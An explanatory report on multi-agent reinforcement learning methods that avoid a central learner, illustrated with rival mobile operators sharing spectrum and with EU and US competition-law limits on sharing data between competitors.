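# Multi-agent and multi-task reinforcement learning without a central learner: methods and privacy guarantees

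## What do a central learner and a joint action-value function do?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves several agents acting at once, such as cars on the same road, traffic signals in the same city, or base stations on the same radio band. Its best-known methods rely on a central learner, a single party that collects the experience of all agents and trains them. This suits a simulator or a single company, but is less suitable for a group of operators (organisations or households that each own agents and the data those agents gather) who will not hand their data to a common trainer. These operators can use methods in which agents learn alone, exchange messages with neighbours, or combine model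 updates. This report explains central training first because readers need to know what those methods lack in order to judge them.

### One agent

Suppose an agent chooses, many times a second, how much power a base station uses to transmit to the phones in its cell. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, such as the strength of every radio path, the traffic, and the power of the other stations. The agent usually sees only part of the state, such as the interference that its own phones report, and that part is its observation. Its action is a power level. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Power Allocation in Wireless Networks* (Nasir and Guo, 2018) gives each agent ten levels, evenly spaced from zero to the maximum. The reward is a number the agent receives after the action, such as the data rate. A policy is the rule that turns observations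 into actions. Trajectories, the raw data in this field, record the observations, actions, and rewards of each run in order.

An action can bring an immediate reward but reduce later ones. The action-value function, or Q-function, accounts for both effects. Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent collects on average if it starts in state s with action a and lets a given policy choose every later action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in the current state.

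Q-learning estimates those values from experience. The agent starts with an arbitrary table. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ open to the agent in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. If the old entry is 4, the reward is 2, γ is 0.5 and the best value in the next state is 6, the bracket comes to 5, and with α = 0.1 the entry moves to 4.1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally takes a random one to keep learning about the others. With finitely many states and actions, the table converges to the optimal Q-function, as Jiang, Su and Lu (2024) recall in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The proof assumes that the environment's rules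 stay fixed, but from one agent's point of view they change when other agents are learning too.

Radio conditions have too many possible states to list, so in practice a neural network replaces the table. Nasir and Guo's network takes 57 numbers as input, outputs ten values, one for each power level, and has 36,150 adjustable parameters. Each update adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap between the old value and the bracketed term.

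### Three operators on one band

In *5 Shades of Cooperation*, Ceresoli, Mezzavilla and colleagues (2026) simulated three mobile network operators, with nine base stations each, in a 3D model of the neighbourhood around their university campus. All 27 stations can use the same band at 7 GHz. If each operator keeps to its own third of the band, the operators' cells never interfere with each other, and the median user gets about 30 megabits per second. If all three use the whole band and each steers its beams away from the others' users, the median rises to about 75. Sharing the band without steering beams this way does no better than splitting it.

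In that simulation the transmit power is fixed and nothing learns. If an agent in each station chose the power instead, the same layout would be a reinforcement learning problem with 27 agents and three owners.

The agents affect one another through a simple formula. A phone's data rate, per unit of bandwidth, is

rate = log₂(1 + signal / (interference + noise))

so a station that raises its power helps its own users and hurts everyone else's. Two stations, A and B, are enough to show the trouble. Each is either off or at full power. A's phone receives A's signal at strength 1, B's phone receives B's at 0.8, each phone also picks up the other station at 0.5, and the noise is 0.1.

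| A | B | A's rate | B's rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 3.46 | 0 | 3.46 |
| off | on | 0 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| on | on | 1.42 | 1.22 | 2.64 |

Each station gets a better rate for its own phone by switching on, whatever the other does, but together they do best when B stays silent.

Researchers write the common goal in one of two ways. With a shared reward, every agent receives the same number after each step. With a sum of individual rewards, each agent receives its own number and the aim is to maximise the total. Jiang and colleagues treat the shared reward as a special case of this sum. *FedCritic* (Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci, 2026) combines the two by adding up the base stations' individual rewards and giving every station the total. The agents' problems remain linked even when the total is split into individual rewards. *FedCritic-MIMO* (2026),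 a study of stations with large antenna arrays, notes that each station's share of the reward still depends on what its neighbours do. In the table, A's share drops from 3.46 to 1.42 when B switches on.

Nasir and Guo address this by setting an agent's reward to its own rate minus the rate its neighbours lose to its interference. With both stations transmitting, B's reward is 1.22 − 2.04 = −0.82, whereas staying silent would have earned it zero. Calculating this reward requires knowing A's rate and what it would have been without B. In their design, the neighbours report the measurements and a central trainer does the calculation. Three competing operators might object to that, and they may not even agree on a common total to maximize. The cooperative methods below assume that they do.

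The standard model of the cooperative case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, and all agents act at the same time, each knowing only its own history of observations and actions. The environment then changes depending on its present state and all the agents' actions, and the team receives one reward. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy per agent. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which means that computing time grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case.

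A joint action-value function is a Q-function that takes the actions of all agents as input. The last column of the table is an example for a single state with no future rewards. It shows that B's transmission is worth 3.17 when A is off and −0.82 when A is on, which no agent can work out from its own actions alone. Because the input includes the other agents' actions, the environment also no longer seems to keep shifting.

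The weakness of a joint action-value function is its size. Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, and an eleventh agent raises that to 48,828,125. Twenty-seven base stations with ten power levels each have 10^27 joint actions. A neural network avoids storing a table of all these values, but the Q-learning update still takes a maximum over all joint actions, which *PairVDN* (2025), a paper on breaking up joint values, calls infeasible for more than a few agents. A joint function also offers no obvious way for an agent that sees only its own observations to pick its part of the best joint action.

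Besides the problem of size, a central learner can leave one agent idle. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, treated two agents as one big agent and found that this failed consistently on fairly simple tasks. One agent would learn something useful, and the other would then learn to do nothing because trying new actions only lowered the team's reward.

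### Train together, act apart

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the usual compromise. The central learner sees every agent's data during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a design principle that covers many algorithms.

Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed in response to the lazy agent, are the easiest of these to follow. They approximate the joint value by a sum:

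Q(all histories, all actions) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is agent i's own history and aᵢ its own action. During training, the agents' trajectories go into one central store. The central learner draws a sample, runs each agent's history through that agent's network, and adds up the outputs. It compares the total with the team reward plus the discounted sum of the agents' highest next-step values, then backpropagates the error through the sum to update every network. No agent needs its own reward. After training, each agent keeps its network and uses it to pick its own highest-valued action.

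For ten agents with five actions each, VDN compares 50 values, while the joint function has 9.8 million. In two-player maze tasks, VDN learned better policies than either independent learners or full centralisation. Training VDN requires collecting all agents' trajectories in one place, but Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023) built a version that avoids this, described in *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

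Agents can safely choose their actions separately only if the action that maximises each agent's own Qᵢ is also that agent's part of the best joint action. This condition is called Individual-Global-Max. A sum of the Qᵢ always meets it, because raising any one term raises the total, but the true joint value need not be a sum. In the two-station table, the condition is met if A's function favours "on" and B's favours "off". Yet no sum can reproduce the last column, because in a sum B's switching on would add the same amount whatever A did. If a central learner fits a sum by least squares to data in which all four combinations appear equally often, both agents prefer "on", and the pair gets 2.64 when it could have had 3.46.

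*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's value rises. This allows a wider class of joint action-value functions, but QMIX still cannot represent this table because B's better choice changes with A's choice. Other methods train the policies directly with a centralised critic, a network that evaluates behaviour using all agents' information and is not used after training. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) found that such critics have both advantages and drawbacks compared with critics that use only one agent's information.

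Nasir and Guo's power control method is a simpler form of CTDE. The trainer pools the experience of all transmitters, trains a single network on it, and sends every transmitter a copy. In a simulation with 19 closely spaced cells, the agents reached 3.04 bits per second per hertz on each link after 800 simulated seconds of training. A standard optimisation algorithm with complete, instantaneous knowledge of every radio path reached 3.01, and transmitting at full power everywhere gave 1.94. A central learner can therefore be very useful, but all 19 cells in this simulation sent their experience to one trainer, and none of them were rivals.

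### One environment or many

The three operators above share an environment because what one station does changes what another's users receive. A different situation often goes by similar names. If the operators worked in three different countries, their stations would never interfere, but each operator would face much the same task and could learn faster from the others' experience.

*Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) gives a formal version, in which n agents act in n independent environments and look for one policy that does well on average. The environments have the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. In *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the environments have the same dynamics but different rewards, so each agent has its own task. *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries*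 (2021) also allows the states and actions to differ. If the environments have no states in common, the problem splits into n unrelated problems.

A joint action-value function is needed only when one agent's reward depends on what other agents do. Otherwise, the sum of the agents' separate values is exact, and another operator's data are just more examples of a similar problem. If rewards do depend on other agents' actions, more examples do not make up for not knowing what those agents are doing. Real operators can be in both positions, competing on the same streets in one city and running separate but similar networks elsewhere.

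Papers use the word "federated" in different ways, which causes much of the confusion. Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci use it for base stations that interfere with one another and average parts of their models. *FedFormer* (2022) uses "multi-agent" only for agents that interact in one environment and treats federated learning as a neighbouring field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) discusses multi-agent and federated learning together as ways to coordinate applications, vendors and network domains. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field mainly by who communicates with whom: agents connected to a server, agents linked to their neighbours, or agents with competing goals.

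In either situation, an operator that keeps its trajectories away from a central learner still has to choose what to send, if anything. The options are:

- Trajectories, or some of them. Dahal and Vaezi (2025), in *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, let base stations pass selected experiences to their neighbours. With 75% less sharing they kept 98% of the spectral efficiency (data rate per unit of bandwidth) that sharing everything gave.
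- Values, meaning the outputs of a Q-function in particular situations, such as the terms of the VDN sum.
- Gradients, which give the direction and size of the parameter changes that an agent's latest data call for.
- Whole policies, Q-functions or critics, in the form of network parameters. The stations of Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci average their critics with their neighbours' and keep their policies to themselves.
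- Rankings, for example which of several candidate policies did best in an operator's own cells, without the scores.
- Nothing. Each agent then trains on its own data and treats the others as part of the environment, which is independent learning.

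## Why do separate operators often have neither?

Few operators would need those alternatives if they could share their trajectories without risk. This risk arises in mobile networks, where rival companies cover the same streets and researchers have tried to get them to cooperate.

### What the data give away

A base station's trajectory also reveals information about its operator's business. Masoudi, Zanouda and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Grid*, studied how three mobile operators in one European region could share batteries and grid connections. They used a week of data from 1,200 sites at 15-minute intervals, including each site's throughput, connection success rate, hardware model and frequency band. A rival could use such data to work out which sites are nearly full and where the owner will probably invest next. If the observations come from individual phones, as interference reports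 do, the trajectories also contain information about customers.

Their framework keeps these measurements at the sites. Each site trains a small forecasting network and sends its parameters to a coordinator, which averages them. The coordinator then predicts how much energy every site will need in the next time window, and a scheduler chooses between battery and grid. The operators also send performance indicators for checking the forecasts. The coordinator therefore learns a good deal about each rival's business, even though the training data never leave the sites.

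### Who would run it?

In *Evaluating Inter-Operator Cooperation Scenarios to Save Radio Access Network Energy*, Marjou, Radier and colleagues (2022), most of whom work for the French operator Orange, looked for a way for operators to cooperate without fully trusting each other. At quiet hours, every operator keeps its network running for a few users. If one operator went "on guard" and served everyone through national roaming, the others could switch their networks off.

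The study sets the cost of a quiet period at 0.01 for a network that is off, 0.90 for one that serves only its own users, and 1.00 for one that serves everybody. Over two periods, the total cost is 1.01 per operator if two operators take turns serving everybody, and 1.80 per operator if each stays on for its own users. If one operator serves everybody in both periods, its cost is 2.00 and its partner's is 0.02. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each operator gains by leaving the work to the other, but if neither serves everybody, both do worse than if they took turns.

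In the simulation, each operator has a learning agent that negotiates for it. The agent can offer to serve another operator's users, or ask another operator to serve its own. All messages pass through a central service, and each agent sees only the offers and requests addressed to it. Each agent's reward reflects its own operator's energy use. A regulator can run the service in three modes. In free mode, the service only relays messages. In recommended mode, it also suggests whose turn it is. In imposed mode, it accepts offers only from the operator whose turn it is, and temporarily excludes operators that refuse too often.

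The service needs to know how much energy each operator has already spent on the others to decide whose turn it is. An operator could skip turns by exaggerating its share. The researchers therefore added a distributed ledger, a record that several parties keep jointly so that none can alter it alone, to report the energy the on-guard operator used. In the experiments, they replaced the ledger with a function that added 10% random noise to an estimate. Random noise does not represent deliberate misreporting, so the study does not show that a ledger would prevent it. A real ledger would also depend on accurate meter readings.

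The researchers scored efficiency from about 0, when nobody cooperates, to 1, when everybody does. The averages were:

| Operators | Free | Recommended | Imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

With three or four operators, a common number for one country, cooperation appeared only when the service enforced turns. In the other two modes, results for larger groups varied widely between runs, which the averages do not show. Full cooperation among N operators saves each of them about (N − 1)/N of its energy in quiet periods, or two thirds for three operators.

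The imposed mode needs a central party that everyone obeys, but that party does not have to see customer data or train anyone's policy. The study leaves out the quality of service that guest users would get, which could cause disputes. All the agents also used the same learning algorithm, so the study does not show how they would perform against a rival using a different one. Marjou and colleagues add that a real regulator might not allow any of the three modes.

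### What the law allows

Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission explains how this applies to exchanging information. Commercially sensitive information is what a firm in a competitive market would want to keep from its rivals, such as prices, costs, capacity, quantities and customers. In past cases, authorities treated exchanges of capacity plans and demand forecasts as restrictions by their nature, without having to prove any effect on the market.

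Operators cannot avoid the rule by going through a third party. The Commission gives the example of a shared optimisation algorithm that makes commercial decisions using sensitive data from competitors. A central learner that sets several rivals' actions from their pooled trajectories comes close to this. The concern is greatest when the algorithm sets prices and weaker when it sets transmit power, though operators also compete on quality.

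By the European Commission's reasoning, an operator gains little legal protection by keeping raw data local and sharing only processed quantities. The Commission's definition of information includes data "manipulated in order to produce meaningful information of any form", which could well cover a model update. The Commission adds that raw data may be less sensitive than processed information, especially if each firm processes the data with its own method.

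The guidelines still allow firms to share data in many ways. The Commission accepts that sharing can help firms train algorithms on broader data. It suggests using old or aggregated data, exchanging them less often, and appointing an independent trustee who collects each firm's data confidentially and returns only combined results. An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful if it is indispensable for real efficiency gains, consumers get a fair share of those gains, and enough competition remains.

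Three mobile operators are a hard case, however. In one of the Commission's examples, three firms with 80% of a stable market exchange cost data, and even aggregated figures could help them collude. The Commission considers it unlikely that sharing passive infrastructure such as masts will harm competition, provided the operators stay independent and rivals keep their access to it. Sharing active radio equipment is riskier, and pooling spectrum, as the operators in Ceresoli and colleagues' simulation would do, needs closer scrutiny still. In every case, the Commission expects operators to exchange only the sensitive information the arrangement strictly needs.

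Firms in the United States have less official guidance. Until 2023, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered a safe harbour for data more than three months old that a third party had aggregated and anonymised, according to Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information*, a law firm's analysis. The agencies withdrew that policy, and in December 2024 also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked the public whether new guidelines should cover algorithmic pricing and data sharing. They were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), a business lobby's survey of antitrust experts.

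A settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 shows how the government thinks about training. RealPage sells software that landlords use to set rents, and the department alleged that the software relied on nonpublic data from competing landlords. Under the proposed settlement, the software could no longer use such data when setting a rent. RealPage could still train models on the data, but only if the data were at least 12 months old and the models did not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. These terms would bind only RealPage. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reported in September 2026 that several states had told the court that the deal does not end their own claims.

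A 12-month delay would matter little to operators with similar problems in separate countries, but a lot to operators that interfere with one another, because year-old trajectories show how rivals behaved under policies they may have replaced since.

An exchange of personal data that satisfies competition law may still break privacy law, because the Commission's guidelines leave such data to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The guidelines do not settle whether a model trained on subscribers' records is itself personal data, which depends partly on whether anyone can recover those records from the model.

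### Distance, turnover and hidden actions

Chen, Gündüz and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Learning in Wireless Networks*, give limited resources, delay and privacy as reasons why devices at the edge of a network cannot send all their data to a central server. Bandwidth is a serious limit for a drone or a car, but less so for a base station connected by cable. Suppose a station makes 50 decisions a second and records, for each one, the 57 inputs of Nasir and Guo's network, the action and the reward, all as 32-bit numbers. That comes to about 94 kilobits per second. For 27 stations the total is about 2.5 megabits per second, less than a tenth of what the median user received in Ceresoli and colleagues' simulation when the operators split the band. Sending models does not always use less bandwidth, because that network's 36,150 parameters take up as much space as about 12 seconds of one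 station's raw experience.

Delay is a bigger problem if a central party also chooses the actions, because its instructions must arrive before radio conditions change. Centralised training with decentralised execution avoids this problem.

Agents also join and leave, and Jiang and colleagues point out that centralised modules become less effective when the number of agents keeps changing. A joint action-value function usually has a fixed place for each agent's action, so if the Orange service excluded one of four operators, a function trained on all four would be missing an input. Averaging is easier to adapt. The coordinator in *Collective Grid* uses whichever sites are available in each round.

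The size of the joint action space is another obstacle, and it would trouble a single owner just as much.

Even a willing trainer might not know what rivals are doing. A phone measures only the total interference it receives. With two stations, any interference must come from the other one, but if a third station's signal arrives at the same strength, one reading fits two different joint actions. Roaming agreements do not reveal the missing actions either. *Spectrum & RAN Sharing* (2026), a study of commercial 5G networks in Spain, explains that each operator still owns and manages its own network under these agreements. The trainer would have to rely on what rivals report, and an operator might have reasons to misreport.

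### When central training is still possible

A company that owns all the agents can usually train them centrally. Mobile operators, for example, save energy by switching off spare frequencies when traffic is low. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) recommends that a central controller adjust the thresholds for each sector as traffic slowly changes, while simple software in each station wakes cells quickly when needed.

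Rivals can also train together in a simulator. *Single and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for AI-Enabled Wireless Networks* (Feriani and Hossain, 2020) notes that agents often learn in simulators anyway, because trial and error on a real system is expensive. Marjou and colleagues trained all their agents in one simulated environment without any rival's data. This was easy because every simulated operator had the same three costs. Real operators' costs differ, and a simulator that reflected them would need figures the operators might not want to disclose.

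Operators could also hire a trusted third party. In one of the Commission's examples, a consultancy collects confidential data from makers of essential medicines facing shortages and returns only aggregated results. A trainer could play a similar role, though returning a policy for each firm goes further than returning an aggregate. The RealPage case shows the danger, because the company, as the government described it, was in effect a central learner for competing landlords.

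Some papers assume that privacy is an obstacle without showing that it is one. Masoudi and colleagues write of a need to protect network data strictly, but they cite no law and no operator that refused to share. They also had data from all three operators. Three of the four authors work for Ericsson, and a supplier with several rival customers is an obvious candidate for the trusted third party. Chen and colleagues call the exchange of raw data "often undesirable" for privacy reasons. Feriani and Hossain list privacy as a core challenge and call a central unit "either costly or infeasible". Neither introduction mentions a law, a contract or a refusal. Three papers are too few to show how common this is.

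### One without the other

A group can have a central learner but no joint action-value function. For example, Nasir and Guo's central trainer uses a network that estimates only the value of one transmitter's own power level.

Conversely, operators can train a joint value function without anyone collecting their trajectories, though they have to compute a few totals together. Suppose three operators approximate their joint value by a sum, as in value decomposition networks. In one step, their networks assign values of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 to the actions they took, which add up to 2.3. Their highest values for the next step add up to 2.0, the team reward is 2.0, and the discount factor is 0.5. The target is 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.0, so the error is 0.7. Each operator can correct its own network using only this error and its own data, because raising any one value raises the sum by the same amount.

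Totals can still reveal private values. With only two operators, each can subtract its own value from the sum to find the other's. The operators in the Orange study would also have to agree on a common total first, since each had its own reward. If a fourth operator on the same streets refuses to take part, the sum leaves out its actions, and the other three have to treat it as part of the environment.

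## What is lost when every agent learns alone?

Operators that cannot agree on a common total can still let each agent learn from its own experience. The simplest version is independent Q-learning, in which each agent applies the ordinary Q-learning rule to its own actions and rewards.

### An environment that moves

Suppose that station A shares a band with station B. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the true probability of moving from state s to state s′ when A takes action a and B takes action b. A does not see b. If B's current policy picks b with probability π(b | s), the probability that A experiences is

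P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · π(b | s)

where the sum runs over B's actions. P never changes, but P_A changes whenever B updates its policy, and A's average reward shifts for the same reason. In the two-station example, A's phone gets 3.46 if B is off and 1.42 if B is on. If B transmits half the time, switching on is worth 2.44 to A on average. If B learns to transmit nine times in ten, it is worth 1.62, although the radio paths are the same as before. This effect is called non-stationarity, and the convergence proof for Q-learning does not cover it.

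Stored data make the problem worse. Agents that learn with neural networks usually keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Jiang and Lu point out in *I2Q* (a 2022 conference paper) that such a buffer reflects the average of the other agents' past policies, so it is both out of date and changing. Training only on fresh data avoids the staleness, but the other agents' policies still change. Some methods label each record with its age so the network can tell old data from new. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a way to ease the problem, but it does not restore the proof.

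### The climbing game

A small game from Claus and Boutilier's 1998 study, *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, shows where independent learners end up. Agent A picks a row, agent B picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| A plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

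Early in training, both agents act almost at random. A's three actions then earn −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average, and B's earn −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both therefore come to prefer action 3, and they get 5.

The outcome then depends on how often the agents still explore. Suppose an exploring agent picks one of its three actions at random, and its estimates have time to settle. Once exploration falls below 12% of moves, A does better with action 2, and the pair gets 6. B sticks with action 3 for a while, because A's occasional random choice of action 1 would bring a penalty of 30 if B were playing action 2. Below about 8%, B switches to action 2 as well, and the pair gets 7.

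The agents stay at 7 because it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its policy alone. The 11 is also an equilibrium, but A would want to play 1 only if B played 1 more than 73% of the time and 2 the rest of the time.

Letting A watch B's actions does not solve this by itself. Claus and Boutilier also studied agents that learn a value for every joint action. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) reports that these agents often did little better than independent learners, because an agent that acts alone still has to average over what it expects its partner to do.

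### Remembering the best result

Distributed Q-learning replaces the average with a maximum:

Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

An agent's estimate of an action's value can rise but never fall, so a partner's mistakes do no lasting damage. In the climbing game, A's estimates for its three actions reach 11, 7 and 5, and B's reach 11, 7 and 6. Both choose action 1 and get 11. Agents that follow this rule converge to the best joint policy if the environment is deterministic, meaning the same joint action in the same state always has the same result.

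The method can fail when rewards are random. Suppose the cell worth 7 instead pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. Both agents eventually receive the 14 and never lower their estimates afterwards. They settle on action 2 and earn 7 on average, when they could have earned 11 every time.

In hysteretic Q-learning, an agent uses its full learning rate when a result is better than its estimate and a fraction λ of that rate when the result is worse. Setting λ = 0 gives distributed Q-learning, and λ = 1 gives independent Q-learning. Against a random partner and with λ = 0.1, A's estimates for actions 1, 2 and 3 settle near 6.67, 4.76 and 4.17, and B's near 6.67, 3.33 and 5.42, so both choose action 1. They still choose it if the payoff of 7 becomes a gamble between 14 and 0. But if λ is above 1/7, B goes back to preferring action 3. The right λ depends on payoffs the agents do not know in advance,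 and no proof covers random environments.

### Taking turns

Simultaneous learning can also go wrong when each agent chooses its best reply to the other's current action. Suppose A plays 1 and B plays 2, for a reward of −30. A's best reply is action 2, and B's is action 1. If both switch at once, they get −30 again, and if they keep switching at the same time, the cycle repeats forever.

*MA2QL* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by letting only one agent update at a time while the others keep their policies fixed. The updating agent then faces a stationary environment and can use ordinary Q-learning. From the starting point above, the pair reaches 7 if A updates first and 11 if B does. From the 5 where independent learners first settle, taking turns always leads to 7.

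Su and colleagues proved that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, provided that each agent has a single best action in every state and gets its Q-values close enough to correct during its turn. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, their formula gives 73 full updates of the table to get within 0.1. In a test with 30 states, three agents and five actions each, one update per turn was enough.

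The proof assumes that each agent learns from data collected during its current turn. The neural-network version also reuses older data so that it needs less new data, which means the guarantee no longer applies. The agents must also agree in advance on whose turn it is, but they do not need to communicate during training.

### Assuming the best of the others

In I2Q, each agent values an action as if all the others responded to it as well as possible. In the climbing game, A's values would be 11, 7 and 5. Jiang and Lu proved that agents that value actions this way find the best joint policy if there is only one.

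The agents have to work out these values without seeing one another's actions. I2Q uses the states that follow. Suppose that each of the nine cells leads to a different next state. A learns the value of each move from one state to the next:

Q(s, s′) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, s″)

The maximum runs over the states s″ that can follow s′. This rule contains no actions, so changes in B's policy do not affect it. For each of its own actions, A then picks the highest-value state among those that have followed that action. The method needs a deterministic environment, and the proof also assumes that every agent sees the whole state.

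Jiang and Lu bound the error in random environments. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent has a 99% chance of reaching the next state it counts on, the error is at most about 0.9, while returns can reach 10. At 90%, the bound rises to about 5.3, which is too loose to be useful.

Jiang and Lu (2023), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, handle randomness by averaging before taking the maximum:

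Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ] )

The average covers only data collected while the other agents kept to one fixed policy. If the reward of 7 is replaced by an equal chance of 14 or 0, A's average for action 2 is 7 while B plays 2, and 6 while B plays 3. A therefore remembers 7 for action 2 and prefers the action that can earn 11.

To get such data, the agents divide training into periods. In each period, every agent picks random but fixed actions for some of the states and keeps the data in a separate buffer. Even in random environments, the agents converge to the best joint policy if there is only one such policy, all agents see the state, their estimates start at the lowest possible return, and the buffers cover everything the other agents might do.

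The last condition takes a lot of data to meet. Ideally the agents have one small buffer for each joint action, which means nine buffers in the climbing game and 10^27 for the 27 base stations. Jiang and Lu say that the method needs about as much data as learning a joint Q-function. The agents don't have to store the joint table, but they still have to try the combinations of actions.

Jiang and Lu tested the table version of their method on 20 randomly generated games with four agents, and it came very close to the best possible return. Hysteretic Q-learning did about as badly as independent Q-learning, and taking turns fell short of the best return because the agents sometimes settled on a worse equilibrium. The neural-network version keeps a single mixed buffer, as independent Q-learning does, and in practice lacks the table version's guarantee. In a harder task where three agents had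 to meet at one point, independent Q-learning always got stuck at a total reward of about 30 out of 100. The new method exceeded that reward in more than four of eight runs at every level of randomness.

In an older approach, from the 2019 paper *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, agents mostly keep a policy that seems to be the team's best and otherwise try others at random. In an idealised version, they end up at the best joint policy with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that satisfied agents experiment rarely enough. If dissatisfied agents in the climbing game choose at random half the time, the paper's bound guarantees the payoff of 11 in 90% of periods only when the two agents' experimentation rates add up to about 0.3% or less.

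### Adjusting policies directly

Other agents learn a policy without choosing the action with the highest Q-value. The most common method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it did than expected, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

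min( ρ · advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage )

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2, the agent gains nothing in this formula by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update. In independent PPO, every agent does this with its own data.

Small steps soften non-stationarity but do not remove it. Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, explain that each agent's advantage is an average over the other agents' old policies, while the team's result depends on their new ones. The update can therefore make the team worse. Su and Lu looked for an objective that each agent could maximise alone without this risk. For N agents, they give agent i the score

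(1/N) · Lᵢ − M · √Dᵢ − C · Dᵢ

Lᵢ is the gain that agent i expects if no other agent changes its policy. Dᵢ measures how far agent i's new policy is from its old one, and M and C are constants. Su and Lu proved that the team's return rises by at least the sum of the scores. An agent that keeps its old policy scores zero, so if every agent maximises its score, the return cannot fall.

The guarantee is almost empty. M is so large that Lᵢ can never exceed M · √Dᵢ. With two or more agents, the penalty is therefore at least as large as the gain. No change can score above zero, so agents that used the proved constants could keep their current policies. Su and Lu's practical algorithm replaces the constants with coefficients that adapt during training. It outperformed independent PPO in most of their tests, but the proof does not cover it.

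### How much does central training add?

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers found that independent PPO performed nearly as well as CTDE methods in cooperative StarCraft battles, and sometimes better. Later comparisons show when central training helps.

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents on the climbing game 30 times with each method. Learners that chose both actions together always found the best payoff, 11. CTDE methods mostly did not. An algorithm with a centralised critic usually settled on 7. Value decomposition networks reached 6 at best, and estimated the value of the best pair of actions as −8.95 instead of 11. Neither independent PPO nor MAPPO, its CTDE counterpart with a centralised critic, reached 11. In this game, success depends on the agents choosing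 their actions jointly, which central training alone does not provide.

In the same study, four agents each looked after one part of a machine and could inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The table compares the total cost of the best of ten training runs with that of a near-optimal central plan.

| Parts that must work | Central plan | MAPPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 50.41 | 54.16 | 54.75 | 56.71 |
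| 2 of 4 | 138.59 | 148.06 | 145.99 | 144.31 |
| 3 of 4 | 303.93 | 310.36 | 310.63 | 309.16 |
| 4 of 4 | 747.54 | 748.22 | 749.16 | 747.53 |

If every part must work, each agent should keep its own part in good order, and all the methods do well. If one working part is enough, an agent should repair its part only if the others do not repair theirs, and coordination becomes hard. In that case, independent PPO costs 8.6% more than the central plan. MAPPO, which uses central training, costs 7.4% more, so it recovers only a small part of the loss.

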